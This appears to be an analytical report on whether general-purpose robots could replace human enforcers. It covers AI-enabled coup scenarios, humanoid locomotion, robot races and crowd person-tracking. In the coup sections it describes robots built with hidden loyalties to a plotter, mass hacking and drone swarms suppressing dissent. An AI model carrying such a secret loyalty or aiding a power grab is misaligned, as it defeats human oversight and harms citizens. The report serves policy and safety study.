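# Readiness of general-purpose robots for policing, occupation and guard duty

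## The work of an enforcer and the argument over replacing it

A general-purpose robot is a mobile robot meant to do many different physical tasks. Unlike a welding arm that repeats the same motion behind a fence in a car plant, it has to cope with doors, stairs, objects and people that nobody has arranged for it. Most companies that build these robots intend them for factories, warehouses and homes. Writers on AI and politics have asked whether the same machines, or military versions of them, could take over the work of enforcers. Enforcers are people whose job is to make others comply by presence, restraint or force, such as police officers, guards and occupying soldiers. Replacing them would matter because rulers need them at present and they sometimes refuse orders.

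The robots come in several body plans. A humanoid has a roughly human shape, with a torso and two arms, and moves on legs or wheels. A quadruped has four legs and is often called a robot dog. An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) runs on wheels or tracks with no person aboard. Small flying drones don't count as general-purpose robots here because they can't force a door or hold a wrist, but several writers expect them to do much of the coercing.

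Any of these machines can run under teleoperation, in which a person directly controls its movements from a distance, or with some autonomy, which means it chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. The two are easily combined, as when a quadruped places its own feet while an operator picks the route. The difference matters politically because a teleoperated robot still depends on a person who can refuse to continue.

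Engineers train robots in two main ways. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a numerical reward for success. A physical robot would break long before it had completed enough trials, so engineers usually run them in simulation and then load the trained controller onto the real machine, which is called sim-to-real transfer. Imitation learning trains a robot to reproduce recorded human demonstrations, and it is the usual way to teach manual skills. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* describes systems that learned from recordings of people teleoperating machines and can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Many recent systems of this kind are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements.

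### The argument from refusal

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, gives the fullest statement of the political argument. Its starting point is that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern and workers to run the economy. This dependence spreads power around, because each of those people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. According to the report, military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Advanced AI could end the dependence. A leader who can staff an army with machines that are "singularly loyal" to him no longer has to persuade anyone, and after the coup he can replace even the allies who helped him.

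*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government can't antagonise its own security forces too far, since they can overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane humans will be. The essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* mentions an old workaround, which is to recruit police from a different ethnic group than the people they control. Robots would be the extreme case of this policy, because they have no relatives in any crowd.

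Davidson and colleagues describe four ways military robots could give one person control of a country. Designers could build the robots to obey the head of state above the law. A developer could plant a hidden loyalty in them. An attacker could hack many of them at once. Or somebody could secretly build a private robot force in automated factories. The first three require a state that has already deployed autonomous robots in its military. They also warn that a robot's abilities matter more than its intended purpose, so general-purpose robots that someone could quickly turn into a fighting force need the same safeguards as weapons.

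Historically, a few battalions have been enough for a coup, provided they could keep other forces from intervening, so a plotter would not need a fully automated army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. Soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side and avoid a bloodbath, so a coup succeeds once they all expect it to succeed. He thinks it would be enough for 10% of a robot army to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90% defaulted to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis.

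Davidson and colleagues consider six abilities critical for seizing power: weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. Nearly all of these are mental rather than physical. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI this capable could also control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. They acknowledge that AI would notably raise the risk of a coup only with capabilities far beyond those it had when they wrote. But they treat replacing a soldier as a single step, and don't examine which parts of a soldier's or police officer's job a machine could do.

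### The missing bodies

A sceptic can accept the political argument and still object that the hardware isn't ready. Even if an AI system could brilliantly plan a seizure of power, draft the decree and take over the broadcasters, somebody would still have to stand in the doorway of the parliament, and still be there three weeks later. Somebody would also have to carry off the woman who sits down in the road and lock her in a cell. No existing machine can do those things reliably. This objection is stronger than it may first seem, because people refuse orders at the point where they have to confront others in person. If machines handle the planning, surveillance and paperwork but people still make the arrests, those people can still refuse.

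Some evidence supports the sceptic. According to Vision of Humanity, Stanford researchers found that AI-powered robots still fail nine in ten everyday tasks, which involve no one resisting them. The commentator Peter Zeihan, in *The automation of war drags on*, names mobility, stability and power supply as unsolved problems for robot soldiers, and doubts that suitably hardened military chips could appear before the 2030s even if development went perfectly. He gives no measurements to support this judgement, though the three physical problems are the right ones to measure. In the *Washington Post* article *Killer robots are on the horizon*, Duncan (2026) described footage, released in May by the San Francisco company Foundation, in which its Phantom humanoid moved "gingerly" as it loaded a mortar.

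Some people who expect AI to have enormous effects also expect robotics to lag behind AI software. *The industrial explosion* guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, much slower than AI software improves, and forecasts a first phase in which AI directs human manual workers. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines master abstract reasoning more easily than perception and movement. Such a phase would be merely awkward in a factory, but in a police force people would still make the arrests even if AI gave the orders. The check that comes from relying on human enforcers would therefore survive as long as the phase lasted.

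The literature on power grabs has mostly overlooked whether robots are ready to do this work. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Hadshar for a careers-advice organisation, considers why power might stay distributed: AI might turn out less capable than expected, regulation might work, or would-be usurpers might not trust their own systems. It doesn't mention a shortage of robot bodies. The profile also warns that strikes and uprisings will be ineffective if machines do all economic and military work, but that warning depends heavily on machines being able to do all of it.

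AI Frontiers answers the sceptic by arguing that hardware is not the bottleneck. It says industrial arms have beaten human arms for precision and force for over half a century, and that they lacked skilled control, which AI now supplies. That is a fair answer about strength and accuracy but a weak one about enforcement, because an industrial arm is fixed in place and runs on mains power, while a robot enforcer would have to carry its own power and keep its balance.

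The argument that machines could replace enforcers is stronger for drones than for general-purpose robots, because drones don't need legs or hands. Amodei imagines a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones that suppresses dissent by following every citizen, and one scenario from Davidson and colleagues has thousands of small drones patrolling a capital and quashing any opposition. Whether such a force could hold a country depends on which parts of an enforcer's job a regime needs done.

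### Eight tasks

Enforcement covers at least eight tasks, and they ask very different things of a body.

1. Standing guard means holding one place, watching it, and being seen to do so. The body hardly moves, but it has to stay powered and alert through a whole shift in any weather. A camera on a pole can do the watching. It can't block the door.
2. Patrolling adds travel over kerbs, stairs, mud and litter, for hours, among people who get in the way. The patroller also has to notice what is out of place and get close enough to look.
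3. Checking identity at a checkpoint involves comparing a face with a document or a database, which is largely a job for software. The rest is physical: taking papers from a hand, looking in the boot, patting down a coat, and stopping the car that doesn't stop.
4. Searching a building takes stairs, locked or barricaded doors, furniture to move and cupboards to open, often in poor light and with a bad radio signal. Someone may be waiting behind the door.
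5. Dispersing a crowd means moving many people in a chosen direction without crushing them. Machines can deliver noise, gas or water from a distance. Holding a line against people who push and throw things takes mass, balance and close coordination with the next machine along.
6. Arresting someone who resists means catching a moving person, gripping limbs that twist away, bringing the person to the ground without serious injury, closing the handcuffs, searching the clothes and then walking or carrying the prisoner to a vehicle.
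7. Guarding detainees goes on for months or years. Locks and walls do much of the work, but guards also deliver food, move prisoners between rooms, search cells, separate fighters and respond when somebody collapses. Prisoners have plenty of time to study a machine's weak points.
8. Using lethal force means finding a person, aiming and firing, or flying an explosive into them.

In practice, one enforcement task leads to another. A patrol notices a man, checks his identity and arrests him, and then somebody has to guard him. A robot that can do the first two steps but not the third still needs a human officer to make the arrest. The coup scenarios also combine several tasks. In the AXRP interview, Davidson supposes that a president with a robot army could order drones to clear a protest, probably by making people go home rather than by shooting everyone, and could have officials who refuse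 to cooperate jailed. This would involve crowd dispersal, arrest and detention, which include the tasks a flying drone is least suited to.

### Why killing may be easier to automate than arresting

Shooting a person is easier for a robot than restraining them. A weapon works instantly and at a distance, so the robot only has to find the person, aim and fire. An arrest can take minutes of contact with someone who pulls, kicks or goes limp. Throughout, the robot has to keep adjusting its grip, using enough force to hold the person but not so much that it breaks an arm or stops their breathing, and the range between the two is narrow.

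A machine built to kill can be small, airborne and disposable, with a battery that lasts for one trip, while one built to arrest people needs enough mass to hold an adult, enough balance not to fall on them, and working hands. The arresting machine is probably also harder to train. Engineers can simulate flight and aiming quite faithfully, but simulating a frightened person in a struggle is much harder, and nobody can safely record thousands of violent arrests by teleoperated robots for a learning system to copy. A successful arrest also creates a need for cells and guards to hold the prisoner.

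Besides these mechanical abilities, a robot that kills for a law-abiding state needs the judgement to tell a fighter from a bystander and to notice when someone is trying to surrender. A ruler who doesn't mind mistakes can use robots without that judgement, which are much easier to build.

An armed robot could also do much of an enforcer's work by threat. Most people obey at gunpoint, and a robot could order a suspect to put on handcuffs and climb into a van. If the suspect refuses, the robot can only shoot or give up, while a police officer can take an elbow, twist a wrist or call colleagues. This limitation matters to a ruler who wants to look legitimate. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that a president in this position would probably not want to show more force than he needs. A regime prepared to rule by killing could manage with much cruder machines.

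### Assisting, reducing and replacing

Claims that robots are "doing police work" or "fighting" can mean three things, with very different consequences for the argument from refusal.

A robot assists an enforcer when it makes the job safer or easier and the enforcer is still there. *The Moral Hazard of the AI Soldier* (Sháněl, 2026) lists the established military uses as surveillance, explosive disposal, logistics and force protection. A bomb-disposal robot protects the technician without replacing them, so the technician keeps the same power to refuse orders.

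A robot reduces the number of enforcers needed when it lets fewer people do the same work. Surveillance software has done this the most so far. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of watching people at scale. Better surveillance can also reduce other work, because a state that predicts a protest and stops it early, as *Gradual Disempowerment* envisages, has fewer crowds to disperse.

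A robot replaces enforcers when it completes a task from start to finish with no enforcer present or on call. The coup argument in its pure form depends on this kind of replacement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the argument from armies to the police, describing a dictator whose totally loyal drones and robots suppress uprisings. The closest thing to an example may come from combat. X-Risk Daily's *Ukraine claims first all-robot military operation, signalling shift toward autonomous warfare* (2026) relays President Zelensky's announcement of 6 May that Ukrainian forces had captured territory with only robots and drones. This is a wartime claim by one of the combatants, and it covers only soldiers in the fighting. Any remote operators would still count as people able to refuse. Capturing territory is also a different task from policing its residents.

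Machines that can't replace enforcers could still matter a good deal by reducing the number a regime needs. If a regime needs 10,000 enforcers to hold its capital, machines that let each one do the work of four would cut that number to 2,500. The regime could then choose them for loyalty, pay them well and house them apart from everyone else. But each would account for four times as much of the regime's force, so a few hundred refusals would do the damage that once took well over a thousand.

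## Walking, climbing stairs and crossing rubble

To patrol, search buildings or make arrests, a robot has to reach people, and in a city that often means climbing stairs. Legged robots have become much better at this in recent years, mostly because engineers now train the gait by reinforcement learning in simulation instead of writing it by hand. The best humanoids now succeed almost every time on clean, regular stairs, but there is far less evidence about how they perform on rubble or in a stairwell full of bicycles and people.

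### How a robot learns to walk

Training starts with a model of the robot's body in a physics simulator. Engineers enter the length and mass of every part, how far each joint can turn and how much torque each motor can produce. The simulator then runs thousands of copies of this body at once, so a few hours of computing can supply years of practice.

A neural network, which roboticists call a policy, controls the robot. Many times a second, it receives the robot's joint angles and speeds, the tilt of its body, and the speed and direction it has been told to move, then outputs a target angle for every joint it controls. The Noetix E1, the humanoid in *STEP* (2026), has 23 movable joints, so a policy that drives all of them outputs 23 numbers at a time. *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction* (2025) ran its controller 50 times a second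 on a humanoid called Oli, and *FastStair* (2026) ran its controller 100 times a second on the same model of robot.

A simpler and faster controller at each joint turns the target angle into a torque, usually by a rule of this form:

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

The first term works like a spring of stiffness Kp that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper of strength Kd that stops the joint from overshooting.

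The policy learns from a score, called the reward, that the simulator gives it. A common reward for keeping to the right speed is exp(−(v* − v)²/σ²), where v* is the requested speed, v is the actual speed and σ sets how quickly the reward drops from 1 towards 0 as the two diverge. Engineers subtract penalties for wasted energy, jerky movements and slipping feet. A fall ends the attempt, so the policy earns no further reward from it. At first the network's outputs are close to random and the simulated robot collapses at once. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely, and after enough rounds the robot walks.

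Engineers don't have to specify every step of a robot's gait, because parts of it can emerge from training. In the *FastStair* tests, for example, the robot Oli had learned to take two stairs in a single stride at high speed.

A policy trained on one perfect simulated body would probably fail on a real one, because no two motors are identical and no simulator models friction exactly. Engineers therefore randomise the simulation. One copy of the robot walks on a slippery floor with two extra kilograms in its chest, while another has weak motors and is pushed from the side. The ground varies too, often progressing from flat floors to steps and gaps as the policy improves. A policy that copes with all these variations has a good chance of coping with the real robot, which is one more variation. *FastStair* and *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) both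 report running their trained policies on hardware with no further tuning.

A robot that succeeds in simulation can still fail on real stairs. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) compares a full training method with a version that lacks its handling of stair edges. In simulation, the full method succeeded in 99.95% of stair descents and the reduced version in 99.82%. On the real robot, the full method completed all ten descents and the reduced version completed six. With the reduced version, the robot placed less of each foot on the steps, and the paper includes a picture of it slipping off a stair edge and falling. Presumably the simulated edges were easier to stand on than real ones. Claims about robots, including claims about fighting or crowd control, therefore deserve much less weight when they rest on simulation alone.

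### Placing the feet

A robot can walk without seeing the ground. It senses the ground through its joints and motion sensors, and corrects itself after a foot lands higher or lower than expected. This works on a lawn or over a low kerb. On stairs the correction may come too late, because a toe that catches the edge of a step has already stopped the leg.

Engineers give the robot a depth camera, which measures the distance to the surface at each point in its picture, or a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Software turns the measurements into a height map, a grid of ground heights around the robot. The policy receives these heights along with the robot's joint angles. During training, it gets more reward when the robot lifts a foot high enough and puts it down on the flat part of a step.

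A camera on the front of a robot can't show the ground directly under its body, where its feet are about to push off. *Gait-Adaptive* addresses this by reconstructing a height map of the area under the robot. *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning* takes a narrower approach: the robot estimates the staircase's dimensions and adjusts its posture and the clearance of its swinging foot to suit them. This should work well on regularly built stairs but is less useful on collapsed ones.

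*STEP* tests how much a robot depends on its camera. The E1 climbed and descended 15 cm stairs backwards, with no view of the steps behind it. The paper concludes that the controller can adjust its behaviour when the camera covers little of the terrain, but doesn't claim that the controller can reconstruct ground it has never seen.

### The record on stairs and rough ground

Robots performed poorly in June 2015 at the California finals of the Robotics Challenge, run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The eight tasks included driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting through a wall, getting past rubble and climbing a few stairs. Operators guided the robots over a poor radio link. Three of the 23 teams completed all the tasks within the hour allowed. Several robots toppled over while standing still or reaching for a door handle. The winner, DRC-HUBO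 from the South Korean university KAIST, avoided much of the risk of falling by kneeling and rolling on wheels.

By the final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge in September 2021, four-legged robots had become dependable enough to explore tunnels and caves with one person supervising a team of robots. The winning team, CERBERUS, relied mainly on four-legged robots and correctly reported 23 of the 40 hidden objects.

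Humanoids have now largely caught up on stairs. In *STEP*, the E1 attempted five kinds of terrain 20 times each and succeeded in 98 of the 100 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the robot crossed the obstacle and came to a stable stand without human help. The E1 never failed on a 40 cm platform or on indoor stairs with 20 cm steps, which are at the steep end of what people have in their houses. Both failures came on the other three obstacles: a 70 cm gap, randomly arranged stepping stones and the backward stairs.

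Speed has also improved. At the Canton Tower in Guangzhou, Oli climbed 33 stairs of 17 cm each within 12 seconds and reached 1.65 m/s near the top, according to *FastStair*. Few police officers in body armour would climb much faster. In the *Gait-Adaptive* tests, the same model of robot climbed sideways, turned on a spiral staircase unlike anything in its training, and stepped over a 46 cm gap.

Twenty successes in a row are encouraging but limited evidence that a robot could search an apartment block, because a robot that failed on one staircase in seven would still have about a 5% chance of producing them. Even if a robot clears 98% of obstacles, and each attempt is independent, it has only an even chance of getting through 34 in a row, and a patrol could meet that many in one shift. A count of completed trials also doesn't measure whether the robot can get up by itself after a fall, which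 matters a great deal.

In *Hiking in the Wild*, the robot used separate policies for stairs, platforms and running, and it had to stop and stand still before switching between them. Someone it was chasing would gain several seconds at the bottom of every flight of stairs. *STEP* trained a single policy for several kinds of terrain, which seems the better approach for this work.

There is little evidence on how well robots cross rubble. *Gait-Adaptive* tested Oli on a patch of loose gravel, and *STEP* tested precise footing on stepping stones. Rubble is harder than either because a slab can tip under the robot's weight, a bent steel bar can hook its ankle, and dust can hide the gap between two blocks from a depth camera. TechSpot's *China is preparing humanoid robots for combat* (2026) notes that even the most advanced humanoids still fall occasionally, especially on rough terrain.

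A cluttered stairwell has some of the same problems. Most staircases in these experiments were regular and clear. In an old apartment block, the light may be out, a pram may be on the landing, and the floor may be wet from mopping. People may also be coming down while the robot is going up. Somebody who doesn't want the robot there can easily put furniture or cooking oil on the stairs.

### Races in Beijing

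The most famous recent results come from races. Beijing held the first half-marathon for humanoids in April 2025. Twenty-one robots started and six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). The winner, Tiangong, took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds. People remotely controlled every robot, according to *China's humanoid robot race showcases robotics strides* (The Straits Times, 2026), and had to guide them throughout, according to *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

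A year later 105 teams took part, and a humanoid called Lightning, from the consumer electronics company Honor, won in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The human world record was 57 minutes 20 seconds. About 40% of the robots ran autonomously. The organisers multiplied the other robots' times by 1.2 to encourage autonomy, and this decided the race. Xinhua's *Humanoid robots shatter human record, showcase autonomy at Beijing half marathon* (2026) describes a remote-controlled Lightning that finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds, with an operator following in a golf cart. The handicap raised its time to just under 58 minutes. All three medals went to autonomous robots.

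The 2026 course had bends and slopes, but the organisers tried to limit other hazards. Robots set off at least 30 seconds apart to prevent chain collisions, and human runners had a separate course alongside. Teams could change batteries at designated stations. Even so, the Straits Times reporter watched robots overheat until they smoked, veer off course when a buggy went past, and trip over kerbs, which are among the smallest obstacles in a city. The fastest remote-controlled robot hit a barricade less than 200 metres from the finish and needed people to help it up.

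At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds and the 21.50 seconds with which Tiangong had won a year earlier. It then crashed into a padded barrier, as did several rivals. Sparks flew, staff sprayed the fallen robots with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday, *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026).

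Physics explains the crash as much as bad programming does. Tiangong Ultra averaged about 11.6 m/s. Even with a friction coefficient of 0.8, about that of a good rubber sole on dry concrete, any runner at that speed needs at least 8.5 metres to stop, and few corridors have that much room to spare. In ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026), Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the sprint a significant milestone but thought the more meaningful questions were whether robots can stop safely, recognise unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

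It is unclear whether the record sprint was autonomous. *机器人“全自主”奔跑！世界人形机器人运动会再升级* (阳, 2026) lists the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the relay among the events that became fully autonomous, but not the 100 metres. Global Times' *The 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games to start in Beijing in August* says the autonomy rule exempted "the 100 meters and 400 meters hurdles", which could mean the flat 100 metres or a 100-metre obstacle race.

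The longer flat races did require autonomy, and in some ways they are more impressive. Tiangong Ultra won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds. It tripped on a rival lying on the track but recovered without falling, according to Global Times' *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (2026). In 2025 the robot had followed the painted lane lines. This time it built a map and tracked its own position on it, according to Qianlong's *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026). That is an advance, and closer to what a patrol robot would need, although an empty indoor oval is among the easiest places to map.

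Falls were common even on a running track. In ifeng's *机器人运动会上演花式摔倒* (2026), a reporter who watched the eight heats of the 400 metres for large robots saw at least four fall. One fell before it was out of the first bend. Another got up and finished, then ran into equipment beyond the line and broke apart. In the 4 × 100 metre relay, only one team completed the race and reached the final. The track was 2.1 metres wide, which is wider than many stairwells, but one of the team's members partly blamed its width for the difficulty because large robots running at speed could easily collide, according to People's Daily Online's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026).

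The 400-metre obstacle race was probably the most informative event for enforcement, though it got much less attention than the sprint. The course had sixteen obstacles, and 吳's *天工機械人運動會亮眼* lists crossed slopes, a seesaw, swinging tyres, posts, a low net to crawl under and a high platform among them. Tiangong Omni, a smaller robot from the same developer as the sprinter, won in 4 minutes 11.44 seconds. The same model had won the flat 400 metres for small robots in 45.66 seconds, so the obstacles slowed it by a factor of about five and a half, to the pace of a brisk human walk.

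Operators controlled every robot in the obstacle final remotely, according to Qianlong's *视频丨从“会走”到“能爬” 机器人400米障碍赛24日完赛* (2026). This was partly because the organisers had dropped the scoring factor for control method, so teams gained nothing by risking autonomy. But every team also judged that a human operator gave it a better chance of winning, even though the obstacles did not move. As of August 2026, humanoids could run autonomously on a flat track faster than any person, but their developers still preferred human control on rough ground.

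Guo Yijie, who heads Tiangong Ultra's development, said in Qianlong's *开赛两天连超人类纪录！解析天工Ultra如何竞速突围* (2026) that turning high performance into high stability and reliability still needs work, and that robots could begin by providing semi-automated services. But the 2025 half-marathon was a poor guide to what humanoids could do within a year, and the obstacle race may well look dated by the next Games.

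### Wheels, tracks or legs

A robot enforcer does not have to walk on two legs. Each way of moving has trade-offs, which the table shows for typical machines.

| | Speed | Stability | Energy use | Access to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | High on roads and smooth floors | Good with four wheels, even without power | Lowest | Ramps, lifts and ground floors; ordinary wheels stop at stairs |
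| Tracks | Slow to moderate on small robots | Good, but can tip or slide on steep stairs | Higher than wheels, especially in turns | Many stairs and some rubble, if landings leave room to turn |
| Four legs | Usually a walk or a jog | Good; can keep three feet down and sink to the floor if power fails | High; the motors may work even while standing | Stairs, kerbs and much debris |
| Two legs | Very high on a flat track, a walk over obstacles | Poor without constant correction | High, with extra effort for balance | Stairs, narrow passages and most places built for people |

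An object at rest stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. Four wheels or four feet enclose a large area, and a low body has to tilt a long way before its centre of mass moves outside that area. A humanoid has a high centre of mass above two feet, or only one in the middle of a stride. It stays upright by continually moving its feet and shifting its weight, so it falls if its battery dies or its computer crashes.

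Legs also use more energy than wheels. A wheel carries weight through its axle and needs power mainly to overcome rolling resistance. A bent leg needs torque at the knee to hold the body up, and an electric motor draws current to supply that torque even when the robot is standing still. The difference matters most for standing guard, where a wheeled machine would do the same job on a much smaller battery.

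Wheels are the sensible choice for most patrols in streets, car parks and corridors. Stairs are the best reason to use legs, but a four-legged robot can climb them. The case for two legs therefore depends on narrow spaces, reach, and the hope that a human shape will also suit doors and tools made for people. That case is weaker than the publicity suggests. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoids since the 1990s, predicts that future humanoids will have wheels for feet and that people will still call them humanoids.

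A force could also combine different types of robot. TechSpot describes a Chinese research paper in which six robots, including humanoids, quadrupeds and uncrewed vehicles, work alongside ground troops to clear a building room by room. The paper estimated that the equipment would be ready in five to ten years.

### Standing next to a walking robot

Brooks also argues that full-size walking robots are dangerous to stand near. People balance on springy muscles and tendons that store energy and return it with each step, but today's humanoids are stiff. When one begins to tip, powerful motors pump energy into its legs to bring it back upright. If that works, the legs push the excess energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds. If the robot falls anyway, its metal legs still have that energy but nothing to push against, so they can accelerate through the air and hit whatever is in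 the way.

Brooks thinks small humanoids give people a false sense of security. If a robot's height, width and depth all double, its mass and the energy needed to move it in the same way increase eightfold. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot, and says he has avoided walking ones since Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, fell when he was standing too close to it.

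Gravity alone supplies a good deal of energy. A humanoid with a mass of 80 kg and its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor has a potential energy of

m·g·h = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 706 joules.

An 80 kg robot toppling from standing releases roughly the energy of a 7 kg bowling ball dropped from ten metres. A bystander wouldn't absorb all of it, because the robot's centre of mass doesn't fall quite to the floor and the floor takes part of the impact. A copy half as tall, with one eighth of the mass, would have only 44 joules. Tumbling down a 3-metre storey of stairs would add about 2,350 joules to the 80 kg robot's fall. At the average speed of the record sprint, a robot of that mass would have over 5,000 joules of kinetic energy.

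An 80 kg police officer who trips has the same potential energy as a humanoid of that size, but a person is soft, usually gets a hand out and tries not to land on anyone. Researchers could train robots to fall more gently, and padding would help. Until such measures work, a humanoid that enters a packed crowd is a hazard to the people it is supposed to control, even if everyone obeys. It would be most dangerous during an arrest, when someone is pulling at it. A ruler who doesn't mind injuries could accept that risk, as he could accept robots that shoot the wrong people.

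Safety rules do not yet suit these machines. The usual emergency stop on an industrial robot cuts the power, which works for an arm bolted to the floor but would topple a robot that needs power to stay upright. The International Organization for Standardization began drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable, including legged ones. Brooks doubts that regulators will certify humanoids to work in the same space as people until someone designs a much safer walking robot. A commenter on his essay who appears to work on Digit replied that the industrial standards were being expanded, and called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely work outside its enclosure in a factory.

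For now, the accepted solution is a workcell, an area that physically separates the robot from its human colleagues. A factory can operate like that for years, but a police force can't, because its robots would have to come within reach of people who never agreed to stand near them. Industrial standards also don't bind an army or a government that exempts itself, so they are likely to delay robot enforcers most in countries that already have other protections against a seizure of power.

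## Finding and following people in a crowd

A robot enforcer has to find the right person and keep track of them. Software does this well when people walk in plain view of an overhead camera. It does much worse when bodies overlap, and worse still when the camera is on a robot moving through the crowd, as a robot enforcer's camera usually would be.

### How a tracker follows one person

Suppose a robot has to follow a woman in a green coat across a busy square. A neural network called a detector draws a box around each person it finds in each video frame and gives the box a confidence score. A second program, the tracker, links the boxes from one frame to the next so that the woman keeps the same identity number.

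To follow a person from one video frame to the next, the tracker first predicts where the box around her should be now. It usually does this with a Kalman filter, which estimates her position and speed from noisy measurements and assumes that she keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed. The tracker then measures how much the predicted box overlaps each new box, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. Many trackers also compare appearance, using a separate neural network that turns each person's picture into a list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists for pictures of the same person. Finally, an assignment algorithm pairs old tracks with new boxes so that the total mismatch is as small as possible.

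The woman looks different as she turns, so the stored list has to change with her. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (2026), a survey, gives a common rule for updating it:

new record = 0.9 × old record + 0.1 × latest picture

This handles gradual change, but it also lets errors into the record. If a man in a grey jacket steps in front of her and the tracker accepts his box as hers, about two thirds of the record will describe him after ten frames, which is less than half a second of video. Overlapping bodies also cause trouble at the other steps. The detector may draw one box around two people, or no box at all. In a video of dancers in *Occlusion-Aware SORT* (2026), overlap made the positions ambiguous, and an existing tracker lost the identities of two dancers.

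People block each other from view much more often when the camera is low. If two people, both 1.75 metres tall, stand one behind the other at 10 and 11 metres from a camera mounted 6 metres up, the camera captures the top 42 cm of the person behind, which is enough for a head and shoulders. If the camera is at chest height (1.3 metres), the person in front blocks the other completely.

The robot's own movement also makes tracking harder, because everyone shifts in the picture when it turns. In an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, a person 20 metres away is about 24 pixels across, and a one-degree turn moves them about 17 pixels sideways. Even a slow turn of 30 degrees a second shifts them that far between two frames, which cuts the overlap between their old and new boxes to less than a fifth. Trackers can correct for the camera's motion, but a walking robot also sways and jolts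 with every step.

### Finding her again

If the woman walks behind a kiosk, the tracker loses her and has to recognise her when she comes out, which engineers call re-identification. Her last known position soon stops being much help. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 m/s, she could be anywhere within 4.2 metres after three seconds, and in a crowd of one person per square metre, a circle of that radius holds about 55 people. The tracker then has to rely on her appearance, which works badly if half the crowd is wearing black or if she takes off the coat.

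*CLIFT* (Devchich, Akhtyamov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracker for robots that stores each person's appearance for up to 1,000 frames. The tracker achieved the best identity scores on a leading robot benchmark, but the paper identifies recognising someone long after they have completely disappeared from view as the main remaining gap.

Face recognition can identify somebody if the camera gets a good view of their face. The 90-degree camera described above would capture a face about 50 pixels wide at 3 metres but only 8 pixels wide at 20 metres, and the software generally needs several dozen. A zoom lens would help but would narrow the view. The woman also has to look towards the robot, and a robot that is following somebody mostly films the back of their head. Gait matching, which compares how people walk, works from behind and from further away. But it needs a clear view of the legs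 over several steps, and a dense crowd hides the legs before the rest of the body.

### Measuring the errors

Researchers score trackers against videos in which people have drawn the correct boxes by hand. The oldest of the three common measures, multi-object tracking accuracy, adds up the errors:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) / true objects

Each person in each frame counts as one true object, and an identity switch occurs when the tracker gives someone a different number from before. The test videos in *MOT20* (Dendorfer, Rezatofighi and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of dense crowds, contain 517,426 true objects. MOTChallenge's *MOT20 Results* lists a tracker called FeatureSORT with 95,027 misses, 25,083 false detections and 1,081 identity switches, so its MOTA is 1 − 121,191/517,426, or 76.6%. Switches make up less than 1% of those errors. MOTA therefore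 mostly measures detection, and a tracker can score well while confusing people with one another.

IDF1 puts more weight on identity. The scorer pairs each real person with at most one of the tracker's identity numbers for the whole video, then calculates:

IDF1 = correctly identified detections / average of true and computed detections

The third measure, higher order tracking accuracy, comes from *HOTA* (2020) and balances the two concerns:

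HOTA = √(detection accuracy × association accuracy)

Detection accuracy is the number of correct boxes divided by the total of correct boxes, misses and false detections. Association accuracy measures how well the tracker's whole track for each correct box matches that person's real track. The final score averages the results over stricter and looser rules for how closely a box must fit.

Suppose the woman is in view for 100 frames and the tracker boxes her perfectly in all of them, but changes her number after frame 60. Its MOTA is 99%, its IDF1 is 60% and its HOTA is 72%. IDF1 is the most informative of these figures for a robot ordered to arrest only her.

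### From above the crowd

The MOT20 videos come from fixed cameras above stations, streets and other busy places. The test videos average 116 people per frame, and Dendorfer and colleagues report peaks of 246. *Multi-Object Tracking on MOT20*, a community list, ranks BoostTrack++ first with a HOTA of 66.4%, and HyperAI's *Multi Object Tracking On Mot20 1* gives the same tracker an IDF1 of 82%. *Hypergraph-State Collaborative Reasoning for Multi-Object Tracking* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly lower HOTA of 65.2% and a MOTA of 80.0%.

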